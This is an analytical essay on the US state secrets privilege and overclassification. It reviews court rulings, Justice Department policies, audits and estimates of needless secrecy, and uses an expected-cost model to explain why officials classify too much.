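Breyer feared that disclosure would break a promise to an ally, which could do harm even if the public already knew the secret. His argument is therefore hard to refute, but it also means that such a secret need never expire. Gorsuch suspected the government's motive but could not prove it, and motive is not part of the *Reynolds* test. The privilege applies if disclosure would be dangerous, even when officials are also glad to avoid embarrassment.

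The Supreme Court decided *Fazaga* the day after *Zubaydah*. Three Muslim men said that the FBI had paid an informant, Craig Monteilh, to spy on their communities because of their religion. The Ninth Circuit had held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 replaced the privilege in such cases. Under that law, judges read surveillance records in private and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress had left the privilege in place.

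The justices did not decide whether the suit had to end. The Ninth Circuit later revived some of the claims, ruling that the government had not shown that the secret material would give it a *valid* defence. According to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026), the government objected that judges should exclude privileged information and not use it to decide who is right.

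On 6 April 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the Ninth Circuit's ruling because the facts had changed. The government said that Monteilh had withdrawn his account of religious targeting and admitted arranging the lawsuit as revenge on the FBI. The Court did not decide whether a judge must test a secret defence, as the judges did in *Molerio*, so there is still no national rule. Without such a test, the government could win by asserting a defence that would have failed at trial.

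### The Justice Department's own rules

Attorney General Eric Holder issued the Department of Justice's *Policies and Procedures Governing Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (2009) after years of criticism. Under this policy, the department will not defend a claim made to conceal violations of the law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. It will defend a claim only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "significant harm", a stricter standard than the "damage" required for a Confidential marking.

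The agency must submit a detailed declaration, a committee of senior officials reviews it, and the Attorney General must personally approve the claim. Previously, an assistant attorney general could approve it. If the privilege would block credible allegations of wrongdoing, the Justice Department must refer them to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. The department also promises periodic reports to Congress.

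Attorney General Merrick Garland reaffirmed these rules in the Department of Justice's *Supplement to Policies and Procedures Governing Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (2022). Agencies must normally submit their requests 40 days before the claim is due in court. They must also keep checking that the claim is still justified and confirm this before any appeal. That duty would have applied to the outdated claim about the station chief in *Horn*. Neither policy gives anyone outside the government a right to enforce it. The privacy group EPIC argued in *AG Garland Issues New Guidelines for Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (2022) that real accountability would still require legislation.

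There is little evidence that the policies changed much. One day after Holder issued the new standards, the government told an appeals court that its claim in *Horn* met them, and then settled (Emptywheel, 2009). In October 2009 Holder claimed the privilege in *Shubert v. Obama*, a suit over government surveillance. He described a careful review and said that the case could not continue without endangering intelligence work (Holder, 2009), but the Federation of American Scientists' *New State Secrets Policy Yields Familiar Result* observed that he did not mention referring the allegations to an inspector general. In *Ibrahim*, Holder recited the ban on hiding administrative error in the same declaration that claimed the privilege.

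The policies may have stopped some claims before they reached a court, but outsiders cannot count those. The cases they can see show no clear change from earlier practice. When the first policy came out, the Federation of American Scientists identified its main limitation, which was that it left the decisions with the executive branch.

### The deportation flights of 2025

On 15 March 2025 the Trump administration flew Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador, accusing them of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. It relied on the Alien Enemies Act, an eighteenth-century wartime law. The same day, James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, ordered officials not to remove the men. He then wanted to know whether they had disobeyed him.

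In *J.G.G. v. Trump*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judge asked when two planes had taken off, left US airspace and landed, when the men had left American custody, and how many were on board. He offered to receive the answers under seal, without the men's lawyers seeing them. The administration refused and on 24 March claimed the state secrets privilege.

The Trump administration's *Notice Invoking State Secrets Privilege* (2025) argued that disclosing flight details would help adversaries track later flights and would expose sensitive negotiations. It said the court "lacks competence" to address such harms. It also opposed in camera review, arguing that Judge Boasberg did not need the answers to his questions. The government had already told him that the planes left US airspace before his written order, and it did not dispute that they landed afterwards.

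The argument about need had some force, since these concessions covered much of the timeline, but the argument about secrecy was weaker. In a reply published by the ACLU of DC (2025), the men's lawyers quoted Boasberg's observation that Rubio had already revealed many operational details, including how many people were involved and many of their identities. The government relied on *Zubaydah*, but officials in that case had never confirmed the location, whereas Rubio, a cabinet member, had made some of the disputed facts public.

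In April 2025 Boasberg found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt, even without the answers. Later appeals have concerned his power to investigate contempt, not whether the flight details were state secrets. In April 2026 a divided panel told him to stop investigating. The full appeals court heard the case on 29 September 2026, and many of its judges seemed sceptical of the government's position, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation* (2026).

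The government also still uses the privilege in commercial disputes. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government used it in 2026 to defeat a suit accusing it of infringing a patent and copyrights on identification software.

### Should judges defer?

Fisher argues that judges who do not read the disputed documents cannot know whether they are protecting national security or helping officials hide illegal conduct. He quotes William Webster, a former federal judge who also led the FBI and the CIA, as saying that unchecked discretion over the state secrets privilege gives officials "too great a temptation for abuse". Fisher also says that the government once used the privilege to withhold particular documents, but after the attacks of September 2001 began using it to block challenges to whole programmes.

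The law professor Robert Chesney disputed this history in *State Secrets and the Limits of National Security Litigation* (2007). He examined published court decisions since *Reynolds* and found that the Bush administration had not used the privilege in a fundamentally different way from its predecessors. Courts had been dismissing suits over alleged government misconduct since the 1970s, as in *Halkin*. He also thought that yearly counts of claims revealed little, because the number of lawsuits that touch on secrets varies from year to year.

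Chesney's study is good evidence against the idea that the Bush administration invented a new use for the privilege. However, published decisions leave out sealed rulings and many cases that settled. A long history also does not show that the earlier claims were sound. If anything, Chesney's findings suggest that a change of president will not solve the problem.

The best argument for deference is that judges lack the knowledge to predict what a disclosure would do. An intelligence officer may see that a date or place name would identify a source, a connection that a judge would miss. A mistake could also be impossible to undo. Wrongly upholding a claim harms the plaintiff, but disclosing a real secret may expose people who have no part in the case.

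Congress has nevertheless trusted judges to read classified material in disputes over public records, foreign surveillance, sanctions and the designation of terrorist organisations. Reading it does not make them hostile to the government, as *Molerio* and *Jeppesen* show. Much of what they would need to check also requires no knowledge of intelligence work. Alsup could see that an agent had ticked the wrong boxes, and a judge would have needed only a truthful answer from the CIA to learn whether its station chief was still undercover.

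## How much classified information should not be classified?

When judges defer to a security claim, they trust that somebody had a good reason to classify the material. Official reviews since 1956 have mostly concluded that the US government keeps far too many secrets, but they have never agreed on how many are unnecessary. Estimates of the share run from 1% to 90%. Nearly all are the opinions of people who had worked with classified documents. The best measurement, a 2006 audit, covers an unusual set of records.

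The estimates also differ in what they count. Some information never met the legal standard for classification. Other information meets the standard, but keeping it secret does more harm than good, or it once deserved protection and no longer does. An estimate that counts only information that never met the standard will be much lower than one that counts everything the government could safely release.

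### The Pentagon's early reviews

In August 1956 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson asked the Committee on Classified Information (1956) to find out how to stop leaks. Its chairman was Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defense, and the other members were four retired senior officers. Over three months they consulted about fifty people, including the heads of the military departments and some journalists. They gave no percentage, but concluded that overclassification had reached "serious proportions" and that the mass of classified paper had made many people in the Pentagon careless about protecting it.

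The committee thought the main problem was vague standards. Hundreds of thousands of people could mark a document at least Confidential, and two reasonable people with the same knowledge could disagree about whether to classify it. Officials also tried to keep secret things that anyone could see, such as the appearance of a new aircraft that the manufacturer had to roll out beside a public highway.

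Coolidge and his colleagues had heard allegations that officials used classification to cover up administrative mistakes. They found no instances and believed any such abuse played a minor part. Their finding is weak evidence because they describe conversations, not a search of the files, and many of the people they consulted ran the classification system.

Later reviews made similar complaints, according to the Moynihan Commission's *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*. In 1957 a commission set up by Congress warned that overclassification itself endangered national security. A House subcommittee observed in 1958 that the Pentagon punished people for classifying too little but not for classifying too much. In 1985 another Pentagon commission found that decisions to classify received "little scrutiny".

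The first very high estimate came from the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on science and technology. Its task force on secrecy, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, included Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. The members thought the Pentagon could reduce the amount of classified scientific and technical information by "perhaps as much as 90 percent".

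The 90% figure leaves out war plans, intelligence and diplomacy, much of which the task force expected to stay secret. It also combines two changes, classifying less and ending secrecy sooner. The task force guessed that even tightly controlled information would stay secret for about five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for anything vital. Secrecy also slowed American research. The members pointed out that the US lead in microwave electronics and computing had grown after the government released its wartime research in 1946. They were recommending a different policy, so their 90% is not an estimate of how often officials broke the existing rules.

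### The Moynihan Commission

In 1994 Congress created a bipartisan commission, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, to examine the whole classification system. The Moynihan Commission's *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) recommended that Congress put the classification rules into law, which Congress still has not done. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* describes secrecy as a form of government regulation that differs from other forms because the public cannot know how much of it there is.

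*Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report, describes how widely existing estimates differed. The commission did not produce its own. For more than a decade, the Information Security Oversight Office had estimated that between 1% and 10% of classified documents were classified unnecessarily. In 1995, the Defense Department's inspector general called the department's classification process "fundamentally sound". But in 1985, the staff of two House subcommittees had proposed new rules under which about 90% of classified information would no longer qualify. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, thought only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets.

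The low figures came from offices that helped oversee the system, and the high ones came from congressional staff and a former official. The staff's estimate of nine-tenths also depended on the narrower classification rules they wanted. The commissioners thought that trying to find a precise figure might be futile and was unlikely to reveal the problem's causes or remedies.

They were also unsure how much classified information existed. Agencies reported estimates of how many times someone classified a document, based on samples taken at different times and over different periods. Each document could be a one-page memo or a report of several hundred pages.

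The commissioners gave examples from their own work. One intelligence agency had classified a memo inviting employees' families to visit, because the person who signed it was under cover. Another had classified the entire agenda of a meeting with the commission because of a single word. Each document contained a real secret, but officials could have removed it and left the rest unclassified. Officials gave answers such as "This is just the way we prepare our materials" when the commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified.

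### The 2004 hearing

In 2004, the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that security requirements "nurture overclassification" and discourage agencies from sharing information with each other. This made the complaint more urgent, because excessive secrecy now seemed to threaten security as well as public accountability.

At a House subcommittee hearing on 24 August 2004, Christopher Shays, the Republican chairman, asked each witness whether the share of classified information that should not be classified was closer to 10% or 90%. The transcript is in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Too Many Secrets* (2005).

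Carol Haave, the deputy under secretary of defense for counterintelligence and security, first said she did not know. Shays replied that she knew more than most. She then said overclassification was extensive, though not because people wanted to hide anything. When he pressed her for a number, she said, "How about if I say 50/50?" Her answer has become a well-known estimate of overclassification, but it was a guess made under questioning. Her concession is still notable because she was a senior Pentagon official who helped run the system.

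William Leonard, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, said that more than 50% of classified information might meet the criteria for classification but would be better left open, because the harm from keeping it secret outweighed the benefit. He explained that the rules allow officials to classify such information but do not require them to. He said clear violations of the rules were a separate and growing problem, but gave no number for them.

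William Crowell, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, thought the answer depended on the subject. He estimated that about 80% of the secrecy around intelligence sources and methods was proper at first but lasted too long. He thought officials classified analysts' conclusions much too heavily because they feared exposing the sources behind them. Aftergood declined to guess, since his access to classified information was "very limited and entirely unauthorized".

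Shays himself leaned towards 90%, after 17 years of reading classified documents in Congress. He said Thomas Kean, who had chaired the 11 September commission, had told him that his biggest surprise was spending hours reading material and wondering why anybody had classified it.

These people had read far more classified material than their critics outside government, and several of them had reasons to defend the system. But none of them had checked a sample of documents against the classification rules. A reader who finds a document dull may miss a detail that would help a foreign intelligence service.

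### The 2006 audit

In late 2005 the historian Matthew Aid complained that documents had disappeared from the open shelves of the National Archives. Agencies had been going back through public records and removing those they considered secret. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) counted at least 25,315 withdrawn records, from ten reviews that began in 1999 or later.

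The auditors examined 1,353 of these records, using the classification rules and the agencies' own guides. They called a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the information clearly met the standard for continued secrecy. They called it inappropriate if none of the information did, or if the agency had reclassified the record without following proper procedure. They called it questionable if the guide was too vague, if reviewers had treated similar information inconsistently, or if the auditors needed more research.

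By this method, 64% of the sampled withdrawals were appropriate, 24% were clearly inappropriate and 12% were questionable. Leonard said that even trained classifiers with the latest guides "got it clearly right only 64% of the time", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*. The results varied greatly between reviews:

| Review | Records withdrawn | Records sampled | Clearly inappropriate | Questionable |
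|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 8% | 18% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 32% | 18% |
| Archives staff, Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 0% | 2% |
| CIA, files that a researcher had put online | 254 | 138 | 13% | 9% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), Eisenhower Library | 134 | 134 | 100% | 0% |

The overall figure of 24% overweights some of these reviews. The Air Force made about 70% of all the withdrawals but supplied only 30% of the sample. FEMA's 134 records make up about 40% of the clearly inappropriate withdrawals. The auditors failed all of them on procedure alone, because the rules then barred FEMA from reclassifying records it had properly released. Some of those records may have contained real secrets. If each review is weighted by the number of records it withdrew, about 12% of the withdrawals were clearly inappropriate and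 17% questionable.

The sample was not fully random either. Many boxes were in use elsewhere, so the auditors examined 27 boxes of State Department files instead of the planned 42. When an Air Force box was missing, they took the next relevant one on the shelf. The Air Force had also revised its guide several times, so some withdrawals that failed the audit may have been correct when reviewers made them.

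On the other hand, the auditors' definition of "appropriate" was generous, since an entire record passed if it contained one secret. In the files a researcher had put online, about 45% of the records that passed did so only because a CIA official's name appeared on the list of people who received a copy. Nearly all of these cases involved one of two names, and the CIA had already declassified one of them, though perhaps in another context.

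The Kennedy Library records also show how much the answer depends on the definition of overclassification. The auditors judged 98% of the sampled withdrawals appropriate. But when library staff sent 405 documents from their first review to the responsible agencies, the agencies found that 319 were unclassified or could be released in full. The auditors may have been judging whether the staff were right to consult the agencies, or the agencies may have chosen to release information they could lawfully have kept secret.

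The audit can't supply an error rate for the memos and emails that officials classify today, because the auditors looked only at records that had once been public and that an agency had then taken back. The agencies were searching for sensitive material, which should have raised the proportion of real secrets, but most of the records were more than 25 years old, which should have lowered it. The Federation of American Scientists therefore went too far when it called the audit in effect a snapshot of classification throughout the government.

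The audit contains one clear case of deliberate excess. The CIA withdrew unclassified documents from the State Department files to disguise which other documents it wanted to protect. When the agency reviewed its first batch of withdrawals, it proposed to release 32% in full and to keep less than 1% entirely secret. It then withheld the whole batch and a similar number of unclassified records. As far as the auditors could tell, the CIA did this to protect genuine secrets rather than to hide misconduct.

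After the audit, the agencies agreed to tell the public whenever they withdrew records, and to say how many. The head of the National Archives said the Archives would never again sign classified agreements about such withdrawals, as it had with the CIA and the Air Force.

### Appeals, challenges and inspections

Another measure of overclassification is how often the interagency appeals panel overruled agencies. Leonard, its executive secretary, told the 2004 hearing that it did so in whole or in part "60-some odd percent of the time". He thought officials from several agencies took a less parochial view than the agency that owned the secret.

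People choose what to appeal, and most who appealed were historical researchers with reason to pick old records and doubtful refusals. The 60% also includes decisions to release only part of a document. But the panel may have been too lenient toward agencies, since Leonard believed that even the classifications it upheld were excessive.

People inside the government can also challenge a classification, but they succeed much less often. They made 721 formal challenges in fiscal year 2017, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*. Reviewers upheld the original decision in 88% of cases and overturned it at least partly in 8%.

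The gap between 8% and 60% does not show which figure is more accurate, because the challenges concerned different documents and the agency itself normally hears a challenge first. The Defense Department reported 677 of the challenges, while the CIA, the National Security Agency and four other large intelligence organisations together reported three. Intelligence employees may have seen few mistakes, or little to gain from pointing them out.

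Congress sought more systematic evidence through the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which it passed in response to the 11 September commission's findings. The law required better training and let agencies consider accurate classification when awarding bonuses. It also required the inspectors general of agencies that classify information to evaluate their agencies' practices twice, by September 2013 and by September 2016.

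In these reviews, inspectors mainly checked whether agencies had adopted and followed the rules. The Justice Department's inspector general, for example, reported in 2013 that he had found no sign of widespread misclassification but that many officials misunderstood the procedures. Inspectors who check a document against an agency's guide can find departures from the guide, but they may accept a guide that requires too much to be classified. The reviews did not produce a government-wide rate of overclassification.

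### From one decision to many documents

Even a low error rate would affect a very large number of documents. In 2017, the last year with government-wide counts, agencies reported about 49 million derivative decisions, or roughly 840 for each original one. At an error rate of 1%, the lowest of the old official estimates, about 490,000 of those derivative decisions would have been unnecessary. At Haave's 50%, the number would have been more than 24 million. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured an error rate for the 2017 decisions.

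A mistaken decision to classify information spreads because the people who apply it are not supposed to reconsider it. If an official wrongly lists the location of a test site as secret in a classification guide, every engineer who mentions the location in an email must mark the email as classified, even if disclosure would do no harm. Colleagues who quote the email copy the marking into their own reports. If the official later corrects the guide, the existing documents keep their markings until somebody reviews them.

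Derivative classifiers also make their own mistakes. The Moynihan Commission found that many of them did not know the proper procedures and some did not realise they were classifying information. Fixing the original decisions would therefore remove only part of the overclassification.

The ratio of 840 is an average for 2017. It does not mean that each original decision that year produced 840 classified documents, because much of what people marked drew on decisions from earlier years. The ratio also varies widely. It was about 40 in 1997, based on the Information Security Oversight Office's *FY 1997 Report to the President*, and about 1,400 in 2016, based on the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases its Annual Report to the President* (2017).

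Some of that change may reflect poor counting. Agencies estimated how many derivative classification decisions they made, and the Information Security Oversight Office said in its 2017 report that the figures were still difficult to verify. A year later, the office told the president that it had begun to reform its data collection, which would take several years and need help from the White House, Congress and the agencies. No government-wide count has followed, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials now classify more or less than they did in 2017.

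### Excess secrecy and hidden wrongdoing

None of these figures measures how often officials use classification to hide something. Haave told the hearing that she had not found people in the Defense Department overclassifying on purpose. She blamed time pressure, misunderstood guidance and the fear of making a mistake. Leonard said that some cases looked like prohibited concealment, but that the ones he knew of often came from poor oversight or training.

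Haave and Leonard both had responsibilities within the classification system, and neither described systematically investigating officials' motives. Aftergood, who testified beside them, argued that the military had classified evidence of criminal abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. All three could be right, since caution could explain most unnecessary secrecy even if a few officials used classification to conceal a crime.

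A high rate of overclassification is therefore weak evidence that any particular document hides wrongdoing. A low rate would not be very reassuring either, because an official may need to classify only one report to conceal a crime, and one report would make no visible difference to a total of 49 million.

### Attempts at reform

Aftergood told the 2004 hearing that the Moynihan Commission's recommendations had "essentially" gone nowhere. He advised Congress to begin with something small and definite, and supported the 11 September commission's proposal to publish the total intelligence budget. The government started doing so in 2007. Two years later Obama's order created a National Declassification Center, another of the Moynihan Commission's ideas. The centre helps agencies release old records but does not stop them from overclassifying new ones.

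In its 2017 report, the Information Security Oversight Office called for rules that would make classification decisions more precise and less permissive. It also wanted agencies to include the cost of secrecy in their budget requests. The government spent an estimated $18.39 billion on security classification that year. The largest costs included vetting staff for access to secrets, guarding buildings and protecting classified computer systems.

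In May 2023 a bipartisan group of senators introduced two bills, the Classification Reform Act and the Sensible Classification Act, after investigators and aides had found classified papers at the homes of several former officeholders. The first would have charged agencies according to how much they classified and used the money for declassification. The second focused on training, technology and a review of how many people needed security clearances. Neither passed as a separate law.

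## Why do officials classify too much?

Officials may lose their careers if they fail to mark a real secret, but they almost never suffer for marking a harmless memo. Reformers have mostly tried to change the classification rules, and these incentives have remained. Goitein and Shapiro (2011) blamed them for most of the gap between the rules and everyday practice in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University.

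### The person with the stamp

The Pentagon's 1956 committee on leaks noted that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for releasing sensitive information, but rarely for protecting too much. Half a century later, a former FBI official called it a truism that "no one ever got in trouble for over-classifying". The executive order allows penalties for both mistakes, but Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that any official had ever lost a job, or the authority to classify, for overclassifying.

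Marking a document is also quick. On many classified computer systems, the writer picks a level from a drop-down menu, which may already have a default setting. Deciding not to classify takes longer, because someone has to check the document for anything sensitive. Former officials in the Defense Secretary's office, who had worked under tight deadlines, admitted classifying virtually everything they wrote before a decision was made.

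### An expected-cost model

A small model shows how these incentives affect an official who has nothing to hide. Let *p* be the chance, as the official sees it, that releasing a document will do harm that others trace back to the release, and let *L* be the official's personal penalty if that happens. Let *q* be the chance that someone challenges an unnecessary marking, and *E* the penalty for having made it. An official who wants to avoid trouble will classify the document when

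*p* × *L* > *q* × *E*.

Only *q* can be estimated from real figures. In fiscal year 2010, agencies reported nearly 77 million classification decisions, and people with access to classified information made 722 formal challenges. If just 10% of those decisions were unnecessary, people challenged about one in 10,000 of the unnecessary ones.

The other numbers here are invented. Suppose an official has written a memo that is almost certainly harmless, with a *p* of 1 in 100,000. The penalty is 1,000 points for a damaging release and 10 for overclassifying. Suppose also that a damaging release would harm the public by 1,000,000 points, and that access to the memo would benefit the public by 50.

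| Expected cost (invented numbers) | Leave unmarked | Classify |
|---|---|---|
| To the official | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| To the public | 10 | 50 |

The public would be better off if the memo stayed unclassified, but the official is ten times better off classifying it. With these penalties, the official would leave a document unclassified only if the chance of harm were below one in a million. If that chance were zero, the official would have no reason to classify, but officials can rarely be that sure, and checking takes time.

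The result does not depend on the exact penalties. With the same values of *p* and *q*, the official will classify the memo whenever the penalty for a damaging release is more than ten times the penalty for overclassifying. The assumed value of *E* is also high, since most challenges fail and the classifier may not be penalized even when one succeeds.

But if the model were the whole explanation, officials would classify nearly everything, and they don't. Some take the rules seriously, and many need to share their work with people who have no clearance, such as local police. The model also fits junior staff better than their superiors. In *Chairman's Foreword*, his introduction to the 1997 commission report, Moynihan wrote that the rule for the "grunts" was "stamp, stamp, stamp", while senior officials could keep a sensitive decision off paper altogether.

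### Status, rivalry and opposition

Officials also have incentives to classify. A secret marking can make a document, and its author, look important. One general said he read only papers marked Top Secret. A retired intelligence official noticed colleagues classifying documents to keep them from sinking to the bottom of a busy reader's pile. New employees see everyone around them doing this and learn that it is normal.

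Agencies also use secrecy against each other. Former intelligence officers told the Washington Post that the CIA had reclassified some of its most sensitive information at a higher level so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not see it. The Center belonged to the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and its job was to bring together what different agencies knew about terrorism.

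Secrecy can also help officials carry out a policy without opposition. A former CIA official said that a "tried-and-true" tactic against a colleague who objects to an operation is to classify the operation and move it into a channel the colleague can't see. In the late 1980s the Reagan administration wanted Congress to approve military aid to El Salvador, whose government had possible links to death squads. It released the part of a CIA report in which Salvadoran officers promised to punish abuses, but kept secret the conclusion that their government was "incapable of undertaking a real crackdown".

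Another motive in Goitein and Shapiro's analysis is hiding misconduct or incompetence. Senator John Kerry read thousands of classified pages about missing American soldiers and said officials had classified most of them "to hide negative political information, not secrets". Senior officials who testified in 2004 thought concealment was much rarer. Kerry had read one politically charged set of files, and the officials had helped run the system, so neither view is enough to establish how common this motive is. Even without it, the other motives would produce much needless secrecy.

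### Weber and Moynihan on official secrecy

The German sociologist Max Weber described a similar pattern early in the twentieth century. In *Bureaucracy*, he compared a political leader facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts, and argued that officials increase their advantage by hiding what they know and intend. He accepted that diplomats, armies and companies with competitors needed some secrecy, but thought officials extended it far beyond those needs to protect their own power. He called the official secret "the specific invention of bureaucracy" and wrote that bureaucracies naturally prefer "a poorly informed, and hence powerless, parliament".

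Unlike the expected-cost model, Weber's theory explains why an agency would have a reason to keep information from legislators who might cut its budget or change its policy, even if no individual feared punishment. Weber also applied the idea to private companies, and thought a secret was safer in a company's books than in a government's files.

But the theory does not predict how much an agency will classify, and leaders can change its habits. Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy under President Clinton, was reportedly horrified by secret Cold War radiation experiments on people. In 1995 she began a review of her department's classification guides, and the review led the department to publish a complete list of American nuclear tests.

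Moynihan treated secrecy as a form of regulation. Most regulations govern how citizens behave, so the government has to publish them. Secrecy limits what citizens can find out, and the government does not tell them what they are missing. Since 1946, the Administrative Procedure Act has let people question ordinary regulations and challenge them in court. A factory owner who faces an unreasonable safety rule can use that law, but a citizen who would have benefited from a secret report may not know the report exists. This helps explain why the public's 50 points in the model have so little influence on the official.

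Moynihan also compared the government to a market in which agencies hold on to secrets until they can trade them for something. He doubted that all of the some 400,000 Top Secret secrets created in 1995 would cause "exceptionally grave damage" if disclosed. About 374,000 of those markings were derivative and many would have repeated the same information, so the figure overstates the number of separate secrets, but it does show how freely people used the highest marking.

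### How excess secrecy makes concealment easier

When officials classify documents by habit, someone who wants to hide a damaging report needs very little help. Marking the report secret looks normal. Even honest colleagues who quote it copy the marking, as the rules require, and anyone without a need to know never sees it.

Excess secrecy also makes a suspicious marking harder to notice. In another invented example, an agency has 500,000 needlessly classified documents, ten of which hide wrongdoing. An inspector who finds a needless marking has a 1 in 50,000 chance of having found one of the ten, and will reasonably attribute it to caution. If the agency had only 1,000 needless markings, including the same ten, the chance would be 1 in 100, and the inspector would have good reason to ask who classified the document and why. Files that record wrongdoing but also contain real secrets would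 pass inspection in both cases.

### What it costs the institution

Secrecy can keep an institution from finding its own mistakes. After the attacks of September 2001, Justice Department lawyers wrote secret opinions defending harsh interrogation methods. Few other government lawyers could read them, even within the same department. The office that issued the opinions later got a new head, who found their reasoning flawed and withdrew them. Goitein and Shapiro think wider review might have kept the opinions from being issued. If the officials in charge wanted that answer, review might not have stopped them, but critics would at least have had a chance to object.

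Secrecy can also keep information from people who need it even after an adversary has learned it. In the 1940s, a US Army project called VENONA began decoding Soviet messages about espionage in the United States. The Soviet Union learned of the project in 1948 from an American cipher clerk. The CIA did not learn of it until 1952, and President Truman may never have been told, according to Moynihan. The Army and the FBI had some reason to be careful, because the messages showed that Soviet agents had infiltrated the CIA's wartime predecessor. The project's official historians also thought continued secrecy was "not illogical" when war with the Soviet Union seemed possible. But Truman kept dismissing accusations of spying that the messages supported.

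People who work with secrets may also undervalue public information. In 1960 the researcher Lloyd Free surveyed 1,000 Cubans and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. US agencies received the results, which were public. The next year the United States backed an invasion at the Bay of Pigs that was meant to set off an uprising against Castro, but none came. Moynihan suspected that officials would have paid more attention to the survey if it had been classified, though he did not show that the planners had read it.

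Overclassification also puts real secrets at risk. The more documents an agency classifies, the more people need clearances to do ordinary work. About 2.4 million people had clearances in 2009. Employees who see secret markings on trivial papers may also stop taking the markings seriously. The 1956 committee compared this to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which many people ignored because they thought it unreasonable. If this leads to more leaks, officials may become more fearful and classify even more.

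### Would the proposed remedies work?

Goitein and Shapiro proposed several changes and wanted one or two agencies to test them for two to three years. The table applies the main changes to the almost harmless memo, again with invented numbers.

| Change | Official's cost of leaving the memo unmarked | Official's cost of classifying it | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.001 | Classify |
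| Written justification that takes 0.002 points of effort | 0.01 | 0.003 | Classify |
| Spot audits that catch every needless marking they examine | 0.01 | 0.026 | Leave unmarked |
| Spot audits that catch one in five | 0.01 | 0.006 | Classify |
| Ten times as many challenges | 0.01 | 0.01 | Either |
| Penalty for a damaging release cut from 1,000 points to 50 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | Leave unmarked |

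**Written justifications** would require officials to explain on a short electronic form what damage disclosure could do. In an emergency, they could classify first and complete the form within ten days. The Moynihan Commission reported that the CIA and the Energy Department already required written reasons for original decisions and found this no great burden. The idea is therefore practical, but the extra effort would deter few people. A form might work better by making officials reconsider *p*. National Security Council staff could not send or print an internal email until they had certified whether it needed classification, and a former official said this had helped reduce classification there. Officials could still paste in stock answers, so somebody would have to read the forms.

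**Spot audits.** Each agency's inspector general would randomly select officials and check 20 to 30 documents from each. The table assumes that an official classifies 1,000 documents a year, has a one in ten chance of selection and, if selected, would have 25 documents checked. Each document then has a 1 in 400 chance of being audited, which is enough to change the official's choice if the auditors recognise needless secrecy. Goitein and Shapiro acknowledged that auditors without expert knowledge might give the classifier the benefit of the doubt.

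The penalties in their plan would also be milder than those assumed in the table. Officials would normally face a second audit only if they had ignored procedures, classified something for a forbidden purpose, or got more than 25% of the sampled decisions wrong. Continued failure would lead to retraining and eventually to the loss of classification authority. Without the 25% allowance, officials might leave real secrets unmarked for fear of being punished over honest disagreements. But the allowance would let them classify almost a quarter of their documents needlessly.

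Auditing on this scale would reverse the recent trend. The Information Security Oversight Office read 161 documents in fiscal year 2024, down from about 2,000 a year around 2010.

**Rewards for successful challenges.** Employees could challenge a marking anonymously and would receive a small cash award if they won. At present they may have to take the challenge to the official who made the decision, and colleagues may treat them as informers. A few agencies accounted for most of the challenges made in 2017, so the Federation of American Scientists (2018) thought the practice could achieve far more if other agencies adopted it. In the model, however, even ten times as many challenges would only bring the official to the break-even point. If losing a challenge has no consequences for the classifier, more challenges will correct individual documents without changing the incentive to classify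 the next one.

The Classification Reform Act of 2023 proposed charging agencies for the material they classify, which the Office of Senator Mark Warner called a "tax". The charge might persuade managers to care about overclassification, but it would apply to necessary secrets as well as needless ones, and individual officials would still face the same penalties. Its companion bill, the Sensible Classification Act, became law in December 2023 as part of the annual defence legislation, according to *Cornyn, Warner Bill to Reform Security Classification System Signed Into Law* (Office of Senator John Cornyn, 2023).

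Goitein and Shapiro also proposed a "hold harmless" rule, under which derivative classifiers would not be punished when unclear guidance led them to leave information unmarked. In the model, this reduces *L*, the largest number in the official's calculation, enough to change the decision without any audits. The rule would not help an official whose guide clearly required needless secrecy. It also could not protect anyone from public blame after an attack, which officials may fear more than a reprimand.

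## When has classification hidden wrongdoing or embarrassment?

Officials with nothing to hide also classify too much, so proving concealment requires evidence of motive. In a few cases, an official explained the decision in writing. More often, there is only suspicion about who benefited.

### What counts as proof

The best proof that a document was classified to hide wrongdoing or embarrassment is a written admission from the time. If the official who controls the document writes that it must stay secret to avoid a lawsuit, readers don't have to infer the motive. Such admissions are rare because few officials put these reasons in writing, and those who do can classify what they wrote.

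A later official finding is usually the next best evidence. Investigators who can read the secret files can compare what officials knew with what they told the public. They still have to infer the officials' motive, and they may have political interests of their own.

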